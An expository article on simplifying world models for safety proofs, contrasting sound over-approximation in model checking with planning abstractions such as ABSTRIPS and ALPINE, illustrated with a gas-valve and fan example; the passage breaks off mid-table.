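# Simplifying a world model for a safety proof: over-approximation versus dropping variables

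## What a proof on a simplified model has to carry over

A safety proof about an AI system, like one about a circuit or an aircraft controller, is a proof about a model. The model describes which situations can arise and what can follow each one, and a person or a program proves that no forbidden situation arises in it. The model engineers would like to use is usually too large for such a proof, so they simplify it and prove the claim about the smaller model. The proof is useful only if the claim also holds in the larger model, which depends on how they simplified it.

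Automated planning and model checking, two branches of computer science, have long simplified models before searching them, but they tend to do it differently. Automated planning computes sequences of actions that lead to a goal. Model checking searches a model automatically for violations of a specification and returns an example run when it finds one. Both work on the same mathematical object, but a simplification that works well for planning can invalidate a safety proof.

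For AI, the question arises from a proposal called guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it. A safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, failing that, a bound on the probability that it does not. Because the guarantee is relative to the world model, the model should cover all the effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them (a term explained below), but it need not describe everything. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract set of states can make verification more tractable but predictions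 less accurate. There is no general method for building such models yet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area and says that sound abstractions of physical laws remain hard to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience and, alongside it, build a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can use.

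### A valve, a fan and a room

A very small model illustrates most of what can go wrong. A room has a gas valve and an extractor fan. Its state is given by the values of three state variables. The variable v is true when the valve is open, f is true when the fan is running, and g is true when there is gas in the room. A state is written as a triple (v, f, g), with 1 for true and 0 for false. The room starts at (0, 1, 0), with the valve shut, the fan on and no gas.

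Four actions change the state. Each action has effects, which are the changes it makes, and can have a precondition, which must hold before anyone can take it. One effect here is a conditional effect, which occurs only if a further condition holds at the time of the action. The action "save" switches the fan off to save power.

| Action | Precondition, version A | Precondition, version B | Effects |
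|---|---|---|---|
| open | none | f is true | v becomes true; if f is false, g also becomes true |
| shut | none | none | v becomes false |
| save | v is false | v is false | f becomes false |
| start | none | none | f becomes true |

The two versions differ in one cell. Version B has an interlock that prevents anyone from opening the valve while the fan is off. The text of version B still includes the conditional effect of "open", although the interlock keeps it from ever occurring.

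The table describes a transition system, which Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, write as a triple M = (S, I, R), where S is the set of states, I ⊆ S is the set of initial states and R ⊆ S × S is the set of steps that actions allow between states. Planning researchers define the same object using preconditions and effects. A state is reachable if some sequence of zero or more steps leads to it from an initial state. Any action whose precondition holds may come next, so a claim about every path through M covers whatever chooses the actions, whether that is a careful operator, a careless one or an AI system that nobody understands.

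A safety property is a claim that no reachable state is bad. For the room, the claim is that g is never true. (Many textbooks call a claim of this form an invariant and use "safety property" for a somewhat larger class, which includes claims about the order of events. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly still, for the most important requirements on an AI system's behaviour in general.)

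Version A can violate the property in two actions. From (0, 1, 0), "save" leads to (0, 0, 0), because the valve is shut and the precondition holds. Then "open" leads to (1, 0, 1), because the valve opens with the fan off and gas fills the room. No action clears g, so the gas stays. Version A can reach seven of the eight conceivable states, and four of those seven have gas.

Version B is safe. From the initial state (0, 1, 0), "open" leads to (1, 1, 0) and "save" leads to (0, 0, 0). In (1, 1, 0), "save" is unavailable because the valve is open, and "shut" leads back to the initial state. In (0, 0, 0), the interlock rules out "open", and "start" leads back to the initial state. Every other action that the preconditions allow leaves the state unchanged. So the only reachable states are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). This set is a complete safety proof because it contains the initial state,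 no action leads out of it, and none of its states has gas.

### Why nobody lists the states of a real system

Three yes/no variables give eight states, and n of them give 2^n. Thirty variables give about a billion states, and three hundred give about 2 × 10^90, too many for any computer to check one at a time. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, in *Model Checking*, their lecture for the 2007 Turing Award, treat this "state explosion problem" as the problem the field had to learn to cope with before it could handle complex systems. Fast algorithms alone do not remove it. An early model-checking algorithm from 1983 took time proportional to the size of the transition system, and each added yes/no variable doubles that size.

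Clarke and colleagues describe how the size of systems that could be verified grew in the eleven years before their paper. The 1983 algorithm verified a simple communication protocol with 20 states. Better languages for describing systems raised the limit to several thousand states. Binary decision diagrams, which represent large sets of states compactly without listing each one, raised it to 10^20 and then to more than 10^100. Clarke and colleagues then used abstraction, which means simplifying the model before searching it, to verify a pipelined arithmetic unit (a component of a processor) with 64 registers of 64 bits each, over 4,000 state variables and more than 10^1300 reachable states.

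Modeling one part of one chip took four thousand variables, and a world model that includes people and buildings would probably need far more. Any proof about such a model would almost certainly have to be done on a much smaller one.

### Extra paths and missing paths

The more detailed of the two models is usually called the concrete model, and the one on which the search or the proof runs is called the abstract model. The concrete model is only concrete relative to the abstract one and is still a model, so even a proof that carries over to it perfectly has not been shown to hold in the real world.

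Each abstract state stands for one or more concrete states, and merging concrete states loses information about which steps can follow which. For example, a system might have four concrete states, numbered 1 to 4, with steps only from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. It starts in state 1, and state 4 is bad. The system is safe because it stops at state 2. If states 2 and 3 are merged, the abstract model can either include or omit a step from the merged state to state 4, since state 3 has such a step and state 2 does not.

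If the abstract model includes a step whenever at least one member of the group has it, the start leads to the merged state and the merged state leads to 4, so the abstract model has a path to the bad state that the concrete model lacks. This is an over-approximation, which contains an image of every behaviour of the concrete model, and possibly more. If the abstract model includes a step only when every member of the group has it, it keeps the step into the merged state but loses the step to 4. This is an under-approximation, which contains only behaviours that the concrete model can carry out. Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser (2007), in *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement*, use the standard names "may" for steps included under the first rule and "must" for steps included under the second.

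A proof of safety on an over-approximation carries over to the concrete model. An abstract state counts as bad if any concrete state it stands for is bad. The over-approximation contains an image of every concrete path, so any concrete path to a bad state would have an image that ends in a bad abstract state. If the abstract model has no path to a bad state, then the concrete model has none either.

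The same argument fails at the third step for an under-approximation, because the abstract model may have left out the concrete path to the bad state. A path to a bad state does carry over, because the concrete model can follow any path in the under-approximation. Bounded model checking is a common example. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes it as restricting the search to paths of some finite length. If the limit is fifty steps, any violation the search finds is real, but finding none doesn't rule out a violation at step fifty-one.

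At one extreme, an abstract model with a step between every pair of states over-approximates every concrete model with the same states, but we can't use it to prove any of them safe unless there are no bad states. At the other, an abstract model with no steps under-approximates all of them, and every system that starts in a good state looks safe in it.

### What each error costs

A planner can tolerate extra paths in the abstract model because it needs only one path to a goal and can check any path it finds by following it through the concrete model. If a path has no concrete counterpart, the planner will fail to fill in the detail and will search for another path. Planners have worked this way since at least ABSTRIPS in 1974. The retries can take a lot of time. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, name them as a typical reason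 why abstraction sometimes slows a search down instead of speeding it up.

Many later planners instead use the distance to the goal in the abstract model to estimate the distance in the concrete one, and use that estimate to guide the search. Extra steps do harm here too. Sadeqi, Holte and Zilles (2017), in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Spurious Transitions on Abstraction-based Heuristics*, give an example from the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With five disks, treating disks 1, 3 and 5 as identical, and likewise 2 and 4, creates an abstract move that would require shifting several disks at once in the real puzzle. Such moves make the goal look nearer than it is. They can also lead to abstract states that correspond to no reachable arrangement of the disks, which take up memory. Sadeqi and colleagues measured both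 effects across a range of puzzles and found that they can be substantial. The planner loses time and memory, but the estimates still never exceed the true distance, so standard search algorithms such as A\* still return an optimal plan.

Even in the worst case that Bäckström and Jonsson report, the plan still reaches the goal. One automatic abstraction method gave exponential speed-ups on some problems, but on others it produced plans exponentially longer than the best ones.

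A verifier tries to show that no path leads to a bad state, so when it succeeds, it has no path to test in the concrete model. If the abstract model is missing a path to a bad state that exists in the concrete model, the verifier can produce a false proof that looks exactly like a correct one. Extra paths in the abstract model can instead raise false alarms, which take further work to rule out and may leave a safe system unproven. Clarke and colleagues state that, for their abstractions and the class of properties they consider, which are claims about all paths, whatever is true in the abstract model is true in the original, but something false in the abstract model may still be true in the original.

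Verification and planning researchers use the word "sound" differently. In verification, an abstraction is sound for a property when proving the property in the abstract model guarantees it in the concrete model, and an over-approximation is sound for safety properties. In the planning literature, Bäckström and Jonsson (2013), in *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction*, call an abstraction sound when every abstract path corresponds to a concrete one, and complete when every concrete path corresponds to an abstract one. In their terms, an over-approximation with extra paths is complete but not sound. An abstraction that is provably sound in the planning sense may therefore be the opposite of what a safety proof needs.

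Whether a simplification can safely add or remove steps depends on the question being asked, and a planner can need the same guarantee as a verifier. *When CEGAR Meets Regression* (Pozo, Torralba and Linares López, 2024) describes a planning algorithm that searches an abstract model for a plan and reports that the task is unsolvable if it finds none. The report is correct because every concrete step has an image in the abstract model. If the simplification had removed steps, the planner could have declared a solvable task unsolvable, with no failed plan to reveal the mistake. A verifier that is looking for errors is in effect planning a route to a bad state, so Păsăreanu and colleagues built their method on an under-approximation. It follows only steps that the concrete system can take, so every error it reports is real.

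## Simplifying to find plans: deleting preconditions and variables

### How ABSTRIPS plans

Researchers at SRI, a laboratory in California, wrote the STRIPS planner around 1971 for a mobile robot called Shakey. In the STRIPS language, a state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. STRIPS gave every precondition the same weight, so it could spend a long time on whether a door was open before working out which room the robot should be in. In 1974 Earl Sacerdoti, also at SRI, published a planner called ABSTRIPS that leaves less important preconditions until later.

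ABSTRIPS first gives each kind of fact a number, its criticality, starting from a rough order of importance that a person supplies. Facts that no action can change, such as which rooms share a door, get the highest value. The program then takes the other kinds of fact in order and tests whether each one is a detail. It assumes that the more critical facts already hold and looks for a short plan that makes the fact in question true. If it finds one, the fact counts as a detail and gets the value that matches its place in the order. Otherwise, the fact gets a higher value than any detail.

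Planning begins at the highest criticality. The program ignores every precondition below that level and finds an outline plan. Then it lowers the level by one, which brings some preconditions back. If an action in the outline now has an unmet precondition, the program looks for extra actions to insert before it. It repeats this down to the lowest level. If it can't fill a gap, it goes back up and looks for a different outline. For example, the top-level plan might take the robot through several closed doors, and a later pass would insert the actions that open them.

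On one sample problem that Sacerdoti reported, STRIPS built a search tree of 119 nodes and ran for over 30 minutes, while ABSTRIPS needed 60 nodes and 5 minutes 28 seconds. ABSTRIPS does much worse on some other problems.

ABSTRIPS drops unimportant variables only from the preconditions, although people often describe it as dropping them from the problem. Every state still records all the facts, and an abstract action still changes everything the concrete action changes. Giunchiglia and Walsh (1992), in *A theory of abstraction*, note that this distinguishes ABSTRIPS from an otherwise similar method that deletes a predicate wherever it occurs. Craig Knoblock's later program, ALPINE, removes the chosen facts from the whole model, including the effects, the initial state and the goal. Bäckström and Jonsson treat the two as separate methods, calling them ABSTRIPS I and ABSTRIPS II.

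### Why deleting a precondition only adds steps

An action a requires a set of facts pre(a) and is available in a state s when pre(a) ⊆ s. Deleting some preconditions leaves a set pre′(a) ⊆ pre(a), so if a was available in s before the deletion, pre′(a) ⊆ s and a is still available. Its effects don't change, so it leads to the same next state. Every concrete step is therefore also an abstract step, and by induction every concrete plan is also an abstract plan. The abstract model may also allow steps from states where the deleted preconditions fail.

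The two versions of the gas-valve room differ in this way, since only version B has the interlock on opening the valve. The action "start" turns the fan on from any state, so ABSTRIPS could well treat the fan as a detail and delete the interlock, which would give version A. A planner looking for a way to open the valve would find the one-step plan "open" and put "start" before it if the fan was off. A verifier would get a false alarm but not a false proof, because version A can fill the room with gas.

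A verifier that explores states would also have to explore more of them in version A, because version A can reach more states than version B. Deleting preconditions makes plans easier to find but doesn't reduce the number of variables, so it does little directly to help such a verifier.

Removing variables, as ALPINE does, shrinks the model. Let C be the set of variables it keeps, and write s|C for the part of a state s that concerns them. If pre(a) ⊆ s, then the preconditions of a that concern C hold in s|C, so the abstract action is available there. A STRIPS effect sets a variable to a fixed value, whatever the state, so applying the action and then dropping the other variables gives the same result as dropping them first and then applying the abstract action. Every concrete step from s to t therefore has a corresponding abstract step from s|C to t|C. This argument can fail if the model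 has conditional effects, because a condition may depend on a removed variable.

Bäckström and Jonsson prove these results for both methods. They also prove the converse, that every abstract step comes from at least one concrete step between matching states. For ALPINE's removal, the two results together make the abstract model an existential abstraction in the model-checking sense, at least in this simple language.

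For a safety property that mentions only the variables in C, ABSTRIPS and ALPINE give the same answer if both treat the same variables as details. In the ABSTRIPS model the details still change, but no precondition depends on them, so they can't affect anything in C. For planners, however, Bäckström and Jonsson find that the two methods have fundamentally different computational properties, even though their definitions are nearly identical.

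The comparison also covers removing redundant actions, so that the planner has fewer choices, and ignoring delete lists, so that actions no longer make any fact false. Planners ignore delete lists to estimate how far away a goal is.

| Method | Change to the model | Does every concrete step have an abstract image? |
|---|---|---|
| ABSTRIPS | Deletes details from preconditions | Yes |
| ALPINE | Deletes details everywhere | Yes |
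| Removing redundant actions, strict version | Removes an action if other actions allow the same steps | Yes, through another action |
| Removing redundant actions, looser version | Removes an action if other actions allow a path to the same states | Not always, but a longer path remains |
| Ignoring delete lists | Stops actions from making facts false | No |

The looser way of removing actions loses steps but is harmless for safety properties, because exactly the same states remain reachable. Ignoring delete lists can be much worse. Bäckström and Jonsson's counterexample has one variable and one action, which requires the variable to be true and makes it false. Without the delete list, the action does nothing, so the state where the variable is false can no longer be reached from the state where it is true.

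In version A of the room, this produces a false proof. The action "save" no longer switches the fan off, so the fan runs forever and opening the valve never lets gas build up. The abstract model reaches only two states, neither with gas, although in the concrete model the room fills with gas after two actions. Planning researchers usually avoid such cases by first rewriting the model so that every condition requires a fact to be true rather than false, which makes "the fan is off" a separate fact. "Save" then makes that fact true, and the abstract model can reach a state with gas again. Whether this simplification is sound for the property therefore depends on how the model is written.

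### Abstract plans that don't work out

Knoblock (1992), in *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, found that Sacerdoti's method implicitly assumes that details are independent of each other, because the test for a detail is applied to one kind of fact at a time. Suppose an action needs a lamp that is both painted and plugged in, and nobody can paint the lamp while it is plugged in. A short plan can meet each requirement alone. But if the program plugs the lamp in at one level and only considers the paint at the next, it has to unplug the lamp, paint it and plug it in again. These extra steps are tolerable but undesirable. Knoblock also shows that ABSTRIPS can make a planner slower when the assumption fails. ALPINE avoids the problem by choosing its levels so that filling in a lower one never changes a fact settled at a higher one.

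Ideally, an abstraction has the downward refinement property, which Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang described in the early 1990s. This means that whenever the concrete problem has a solution, a planner can fill in every abstract plan to get a concrete one. The planner then never has to go back and look for another abstract plan.

Bäckström and Jonsson distinguish three ways to make "fill in" precise. The weakest requires only that if a path joins two abstract states, some path joins two corresponding concrete states. The concrete path need not resemble the abstract one. A stronger version requires the concrete path to pass through states that match the abstract ones, in the same order, so that a planner can use the abstract states as subgoals. In the strongest version, any choice of matching states works, so the planner never has to reconsider a choice.

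Downward refinement is useful to a verifier because it reduces false alarms, but it doesn't replace the need to keep every concrete step. An abstract model with no steps also has downward refinement, since it has no plans that could fail.

Plans that a planner can't fill in often pass through abstract states with no useful counterpart in the concrete model. In *The computational complexity of avoiding spurious states in state space abstraction*, Zilles and Holte (2010) call an abstract state spurious for a given goal if it has an abstract path to the goal but none of the concrete states it stands for has a concrete path there. Their first example is the four-state system described earlier, where merging 2 and 3 makes state 1 spurious for the goal 4. For safety, the relevant states are instead those that can be reached from the start in the abstract model but correspond to no reachable concrete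 state, which is how Bäckström and Jonsson define spurious states.

Dropping variables can create many spurious states. Zilles and Holte used the blocks world, a standard test problem about stacking blocks, with seven blocks and four places on the table. It has 604,800 reachable states. They dropped the variables that record what is on top of blocks 1 to 4, which maps the reachable states to 89,400 abstract ones. But the abstract model also reaches 1,221,320 spurious states, for a total of 1,310,720, more than twice as many as in the original model.

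For example, suppose that in an abstract state blocks 7, 6, 5 and 4 form a tower, with block 4 on top of block 5, and the other three places on the table are empty. Blocks 1, 2 and 3 must then be somewhere above block 4. The concrete action that moves block 4 from block 5 to block 3 is impossible here, because it requires the tops of blocks 3 and 4 to be clear. Dropping the variables removed those two preconditions, so the abstract action is available. After it, the top of block 5 is clear and the three places on the table are still empty, so blocks 1 to 4 could only be in the air.

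Planners remove many spurious states by finding mutual exclusions, which are pairs of facts that can never hold together in the states that matter. In this example, a standard automatic method left only 1,541 spurious states, and adding rules that Zilles and Holte wrote by hand reduced that to 600. Even so, a standard search algorithm expanded 361,861 nodes on average after the automatic filtering, compared with 287,954 with no spurious states. A verifier can filter in a similar way, provided someone has proved that no reachable concrete state corresponds to any abstract state it discards.

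Zilles and Holte prove that it is computationally hard, in general, to decide whether a given abstraction is free of spurious states, and also to decide whether a given model has any such abstraction, though they identify special cases where it is easy. The encoding matters too. One natural way of writing a blocks-world variant allows no abstraction free of spurious states, while an equivalent way makes one easy to find. Bäckström and Jonsson add that an abstraction without spurious states always lets a planner fill in its abstract plans without backtracking to the abstract level, but that some abstractions with spurious states allow this as well.

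### Gaining theorems and losing them

So far the models have been transition systems. One can also describe a system by a theory, a set of axioms from which a person or a program derives theorems by rules of inference. Giunchiglia and Walsh use this description to compare abstractions from all over artificial intelligence. For them an abstraction is a translation f that turns each formula α of the concrete theory into a formula f(α) of the abstract one. They classify abstractions by what happens to the theorems:

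- An abstraction is theorem-increasing if, whenever α is a theorem of the concrete theory, f(α) is a theorem of the abstract theory.
- An abstraction is theorem-decreasing if, whenever f(α) is a theorem of the abstract theory, α is a theorem of the concrete theory.

An abstraction with both properties is theorem-constant. Such abstractions exist, but Giunchiglia and Walsh argue that they rarely make proofs much simpler.

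A deductive safety proof derives the safety claim as a theorem. If the claim is proved in the abstract theory, a theorem-decreasing abstraction guarantees that it is also a theorem of the concrete theory. A theorem-increasing abstraction doesn't guarantee this, because the claim might be one of the theorems it added. The simplest theorem-decreasing abstraction deletes whole axioms. Anything that follows from the remaining axioms also follows from the full set.

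Giunchiglia and Walsh prove that ABSTRIPS is theorem-increasing. It deletes a condition from inside an axiom, which lets more be proved, whereas deleting the whole axiom would let less be proved. For example, an axiom might say "if the robot is at the door and the door is open, then after going through it the robot is in the next room". Without the condition that the door is open, the axiom makes a stronger claim, because it also covers closed doors.

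This is consistent with the earlier result that deleting preconditions is safe for a verifier. ABSTRIPS tries to prove that some plan exists, while a safety property is a claim that no plan leads to a bad state. Deleting preconditions can only add plans, which can make safety claims false but never true. So an abstraction can be theorem-increasing for claims that a plan exists and theorem-decreasing for claims that none does.

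This gives a second way to prove safety, which Giunchiglia and Walsh would call a negative deductive use of a theorem-increasing abstraction. If "some plan reaches a bad state" is not a theorem of the abstract theory, it is not a theorem of the concrete theory either. Gelernter's early geometry program used the same kind of reasoning when it checked subgoals against a particular interpretation of the axioms and discarded the false ones, since they couldn't be theorems.

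Using this for safety requires two things. First, someone has to show that the claim that the system can reach the bad state is not a theorem, and a search that ran for a while without finding a proof doesn't show this. Second, the theory has to settle whether the system can reach the bad state. An incomplete set of axioms may leave that open, and then the lack of a proof that it can doesn't show that it can't. A transition system has no such gaps because it specifies every step.

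Most of the abstractions that Giunchiglia and Walsh examined were built to help find proofs, and ten of the fourteen in their summary are theorem-increasing. They recommend this kind for finding proofs because a program guided by the abstract theory should not miss theorems of the concrete one. The advice makes sense when the program then constructs a concrete proof, which exposes any false abstract theorem. Someone who stops at the abstract proof doesn't have this check. Imielinski, whose work they discuss, applied both a theorem-increasing and a theorem-decreasing abstraction to a database. The first overestimates the set of correct answers and the second underestimates it, so the true set lies between them.

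### A theory that proves everything

Theorem-increasing abstractions have another problem, which matters more for safety than for planning. In *The Inevitability of Inconsistent Abstract Spaces*, Giunchiglia and Walsh (1993) cite an example from Nils Nilsson's 1980 textbook on artificial intelligence. After an ABSTRIPS-style simplification of a blocks problem, ON(A,C) and ON(C,A) both hold, so each block is on top of the other. This can happen because, without the preconditions that blocks must be clear, a plan can put A on C and then C on A.

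Suppose the theory also has an axiom that two blocks are never on top of each other. It now proves some statement P and its negation, not-P, so it is inconsistent. "P or Q" follows from P for any statement Q, and Q then follows from "P or Q" and not-P. Q could be "there is never gas in the room" or "there is gas in the room". The theory therefore proves every formula in its language, including any safety claim, and each step of these proofs is valid.

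Giunchiglia and Walsh prove that for practically every theorem-increasing abstraction in use, there is a consistent concrete theory that the abstraction makes inconsistent. Choosing carefully among these abstractions therefore can't rule out inconsistency in advance if users are free to choose the axioms. The proof requires only mild conditions, mainly that both theories treat negation in the usual way, that the abstraction f translates "not α" as "not f(α)", and that f adds a theorem for some set of axioms.

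The proof constructs a consistent concrete theory whose abstraction is inconsistent. It starts with a formula φ that is not a theorem of the concrete theory, although f(φ) is a theorem of the abstract one, and adds not-φ to the concrete axioms. The concrete theory stays consistent because it could not prove φ. The abstract theory gains the axiom not-f(φ), but it could already prove f(φ), so it becomes inconsistent.

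In the door example, the concrete axioms are that the robot is at the door and that going through an open door leads to the next room. They leave undecided whether the door is open. The formula φ is "after trying to go through, the robot is in the next room". It isn't a concrete theorem, but deleting the precondition that the door is open makes it an abstract one. Adding the axiom that the robot does not end up in the next room keeps the concrete theory consistent, since the door may be closed, but makes the abstract theory inconsistent. A safety engineer would naturally add this axiom if the robot is not supposed to be in the next room.

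Nilsson thought that a contradictory state description caused no problems, but Josh Tenenberg, another planning researcher, objected that once a plan has reached such a state, nothing constrains which actions it can take next. Giunchiglia and Walsh see some merit in Nilsson's view, since many abstract proofs never use the contradiction and can still guide a search. Proofs that do use it never lead to a concrete proof, so the planner wastes time on them. Giunchiglia and Walsh conclude that a system should deal with the problem case by case as it runs. Tenenberg's objection seems more relevant to a safety proof, because nobody will notice that the proof rests on a contradiction unless they try to translate it back into the concrete theory.

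Theorem-decreasing abstractions don't have this problem. If the abstract theory proved every formula, the concrete theory would too, so it would already have been inconsistent. Tenenberg proposed a similar abstraction for merging two predicates. If "bottle" and "cup" both become "container", the fact that something is a bottle and not a cup turns into the contradiction that it is a container and not a container. To avoid such contradictions, his method keeps axioms that contain no negation, but keeps any other axiom only if the concrete theory proves every formula that the abstraction translates in the same way. Giunchiglia and Walsh show that a slightly stricter version, without the exception for negation-free axioms, is theorem-decreasing. They object that choosing the axioms can take an arbitrary amount of theorem proving in the concrete theory, and that in general no algorithm can make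 the choice. Tenenberg suggested limiting the effort and leaving out whatever the program fails to prove in time, which keeps the abstract theory consistent but loses a few more theorems.

The same simplification does less damage in a transition system. A state in which A is on C and C is on A is just another combination of values, and a search can continue from it as from any other state. The search may then reach a bad state that the concrete model never reaches, and someone will have to work out that the alarm is false.

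## Simplifying to prove safety: existential abstraction

Planning researchers usually delete something from the text of a model and then work out how the deletion changed the model's steps. Model-checking researchers usually start by choosing which concrete states to treat as the same, and a fixed rule then determines the steps of the abstract model. Whichever states they merge, the rule gives every concrete step a corresponding abstract step, so a poor choice can cause false alarms but not a false proof of safety.

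### The rule and its guarantee

Let M = (S, I, R) be the concrete model. An abstraction function h assigns an abstract state h(s) to every concrete state s. The abstract model then follows from three rules:

- There is an abstract step from a to b if and only if some concrete states s and t have h(s) = a, h(t) = b and a step from s to t.
- An abstract state a is initial if and only if some initial concrete state s has h(s) = a.
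- An abstract state a is bad if and only if some bad concrete state s has h(s) = a.

Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, calls this existential abstraction, because one concrete example is enough to put a step into the abstract model. Clarke and colleagues call the result the minimal abstraction, since every over-approximation that uses the same h must contain these steps and initial states. Adding more steps keeps the abstract model sound for safety properties but makes it less precise.

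A safety proof carries over to the concrete model if the abstract model contains an image of every concrete path from an initial state. Existential abstraction guarantees this, by induction on the number of steps. A path with no steps is an initial state s₀, and h(s₀) is initial by the second rule. Suppose that the path s₀, …, sₙ has the image h(s₀), …, h(sₙ), and that the concrete model has a step from sₙ to sₙ₊₁. By the first rule, the abstract model has a step from h(sₙ) to h(sₙ₊₁), so the image extends by one step. With the third rule, this gives the preservation theorem: if the abstract model can't reach a bad state, the concrete model can't either.

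Nothing in this proof depends on h being a sensible choice, or on the number of concrete states being finite.

The converse is false, as the four-state system showed earlier, where merging states 2 and 3 raised a false alarm.

The third rule limits which states an engineer can usefully merge. In the gas-valve room, a function that ignored g would map (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) to the same abstract state. The second state has gas, so the initial abstract state would already be bad and the proof would fail there. The abstract model generally has to keep the variables that the safety property mentions.

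### Which claims carry over

The proof uses h only to match states, and it also works with a looser kind of matching called a simulation relation, which can match one concrete state with several abstract ones. Grumberg's definition requires a simulation relation H to match every initial concrete state with some initial abstract state. It also requires that whenever H matches s with a, the two states agree on all the basic facts a property can mention, and that for every concrete step from s to some t, there is an abstract step from a to some b that H matches with t. The function h gives a simulation relation if the basic facts concern only abstract values. For example, if h keeps only whether x is even or odd, "x is even" is such a fact.

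Simulation is transitive, so if a second model simulates the first and a third simulates the second, the third also simulates the first. An engineer can therefore simplify a model in stages and prove only that each new model simulates the one before it.

Safety properties are not the only claims that carry over. Model checkers often state properties in a temporal logic called CTL\*, which can say that something holds on all paths from a state or on some path from it. The claims about all paths that Clarke and colleagues showed to carry over are the CTL\* formulas that never say "on some path". (Negation may apply only to basic facts here, because "not all paths" is another way of saying "some path".) Grumberg's sample properties include both kinds:

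| Claim | Paths it speaks of | Does an abstract proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Two processes are never in their critical sections at once | All | Yes |
| Every request is eventually granted | All | Yes |
| Some path leads to a request | Some | No |
| From every reachable state, some path leads to a reset | All, then some | No |

A claim that some path exists carries over only from the concrete model to the abstract one, because an extra abstract path can make the claim true when no concrete path does.

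The second claim in the table carries over, but extra paths can make claims of this kind hard to prove. For example, suppose a timer counts down from 200 to zero, and the abstraction records only whether the count is zero or positive. The concrete step from 1 to 0 becomes an abstract step from positive to zero. The step from 2 to 1 becomes a step from positive to positive, which an abstract path can repeat forever. The timer always reaches zero, but this cannot be proved in the abstract model.

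Merging can also hide a deadlock, a state with no next step, by combining it with a state that has one. Clarke and colleagues note that ruling out deadlock in the abstract model requires proving the stronger claim that the system makes progress on every path. According to a footnote, one of the three thinks people should prove this anyway, because he or she "prefers systems that will do something useful to those that might".

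Some abstractions preserve claims in both directions, which Grumberg calls strong preservation. This requires the two models to match each other step for step, a relation called bisimulation, which ensures that every CTL\* formula has the same truth value in both. Clarke and colleagues give few details of this exact case because, in their experience, requiring it allows very little simplification. Weak preservation, in which only proofs carry over, permits much smaller models but more often fails to settle whether a claim holds in the original.

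### Abstract interpretation

Proving things about a system by deliberately overestimating what it can do is an older idea than its use in model checking. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977 for analysing computer programs. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, describes it as a general method for proving computing systems correct by soundly approximating their semantics, the mathematical account of what they do. The theory uses a function α, which turns a set of concrete states into an abstract description, and a function γ, which turns a description back into the set of all concrete states that fit it. Applying α and then γ may add states but must never lose any, so X ⊆ γ(α(X)) for every set X.

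In version B of the room, where the interlock prevents anyone from opening the valve while the fan is off, the description could list the values each variable may take. At the start, v may be 0, f may be 1 and g may be 0. "Open" adds 1 to the list for v, and "save" adds 0 to the list for f. After that, no action adds anything, because "open" produces gas only when the fan is off, and the interlock blocks it then. The final description fits four concrete states. One of them, with the valve open, the fan off and no gas, is unreachable, but none of the four has gas, so version B is safe.

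Planners can use the same calculation. In *Abstract Interpretation for Generalized Heuristic Search in Model-Based Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Tenenbaum and Mansinghka (2022) observe that overestimating the reachable states lets a program analyser rule out errors and a planner rule out goals. They also apply the calculation to richer variables, such as an aircraft's fuel, which an abstract state can describe as an interval from 0 to 1,000. For yes/no variables, the number of rounds before the goal becomes possible equals a standard distance estimate that planners compute by ignoring delete lists. Ignoring delete lists produced a false proof for the room earlier because "save" then had no effect. That can't happen here, because "save" adds "off" to the fan's possible values, and any condition that needs the fan off can then hold.

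Clarke, Grumberg and Long brought the idea to model checking. Cousot and Cousot (1999) credit a 1992 version of that work with first approximating infinite or very large transition systems by finite ones that existing algorithms could search. The function h plays the role of α. Clarke and colleagues explain that most earlier abstract interpretation was designed for compilers, where the goal is to find facts about the possible values at each point of a very large program, and speed matters more than accuracy. A correctness proof must track the order of events more precisely. The user also has to invent new abstractions for each problem, so their tool derives the abstract model automatically from the program and a choice of h. This automation limits the tool to finite ranges of values.

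Clarke and colleagues got their largest gains from merging values rather than removing variables. For example, they verified a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and reports an overflow if the result doesn't fit in 16 bits, which was impractical to check directly. They replaced one factor and the output by their remainders after division by m, which works because the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors. They kept every bit of the other factor, since those bits control the additions. They ran the check for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these numbers share a common factor, and their product is 110,880, more than the 65,536 possible outputs, so by the Chinese remainder theorem the five remainders determine the output. The whole verification took just under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time.

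A multiplier that reported an overflow every time would also have passed the first check. Clarke and colleagues therefore checked the overflow signal with a second abstraction, which kept only the number of binary digits in each value. If the two factors have at most 16 digits between them, the product fits, and if they have 18 or more, it doesn't. With 17, the digit counts alone don't determine whether it fits. The second check took less than a minute.

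### Dropping a variable exactly

Removing variables is a special case of existential abstraction. Write each concrete state as a pair (x, z), where x stands for the variables to keep and z for those to drop, and let h(x, z) = x. Primes mark the values after a step. The first rule then becomes

R′(x, x′) = ∃z, z′ R(x, z, x′, z′).

An abstract step from x to x′ exists when some values of the dropped variables, before and after the step, make it a concrete step. For models with only unconditional effects, ALPINE's deletions already give this abstraction. The room has a conditional effect that depends on the fan, so we have to compute the formula for it.

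Suppose that an engineer drops f and keeps v and g. An abstract state is now a pair (v, g), and the initial state is (0, 0). For each action, one tries both values of f and collects the results:

| Action | Abstract steps in version A | Abstract steps in version B |
|---|---|---|
| open | From (v, 0) to (1, 0) and to (1, 1); from (v, 1) to (1, 1) | From (v, 0) to (1, 0); from (v, 1) to (1, 1) |
| shut | From (v, g) to (0, g) | The same |
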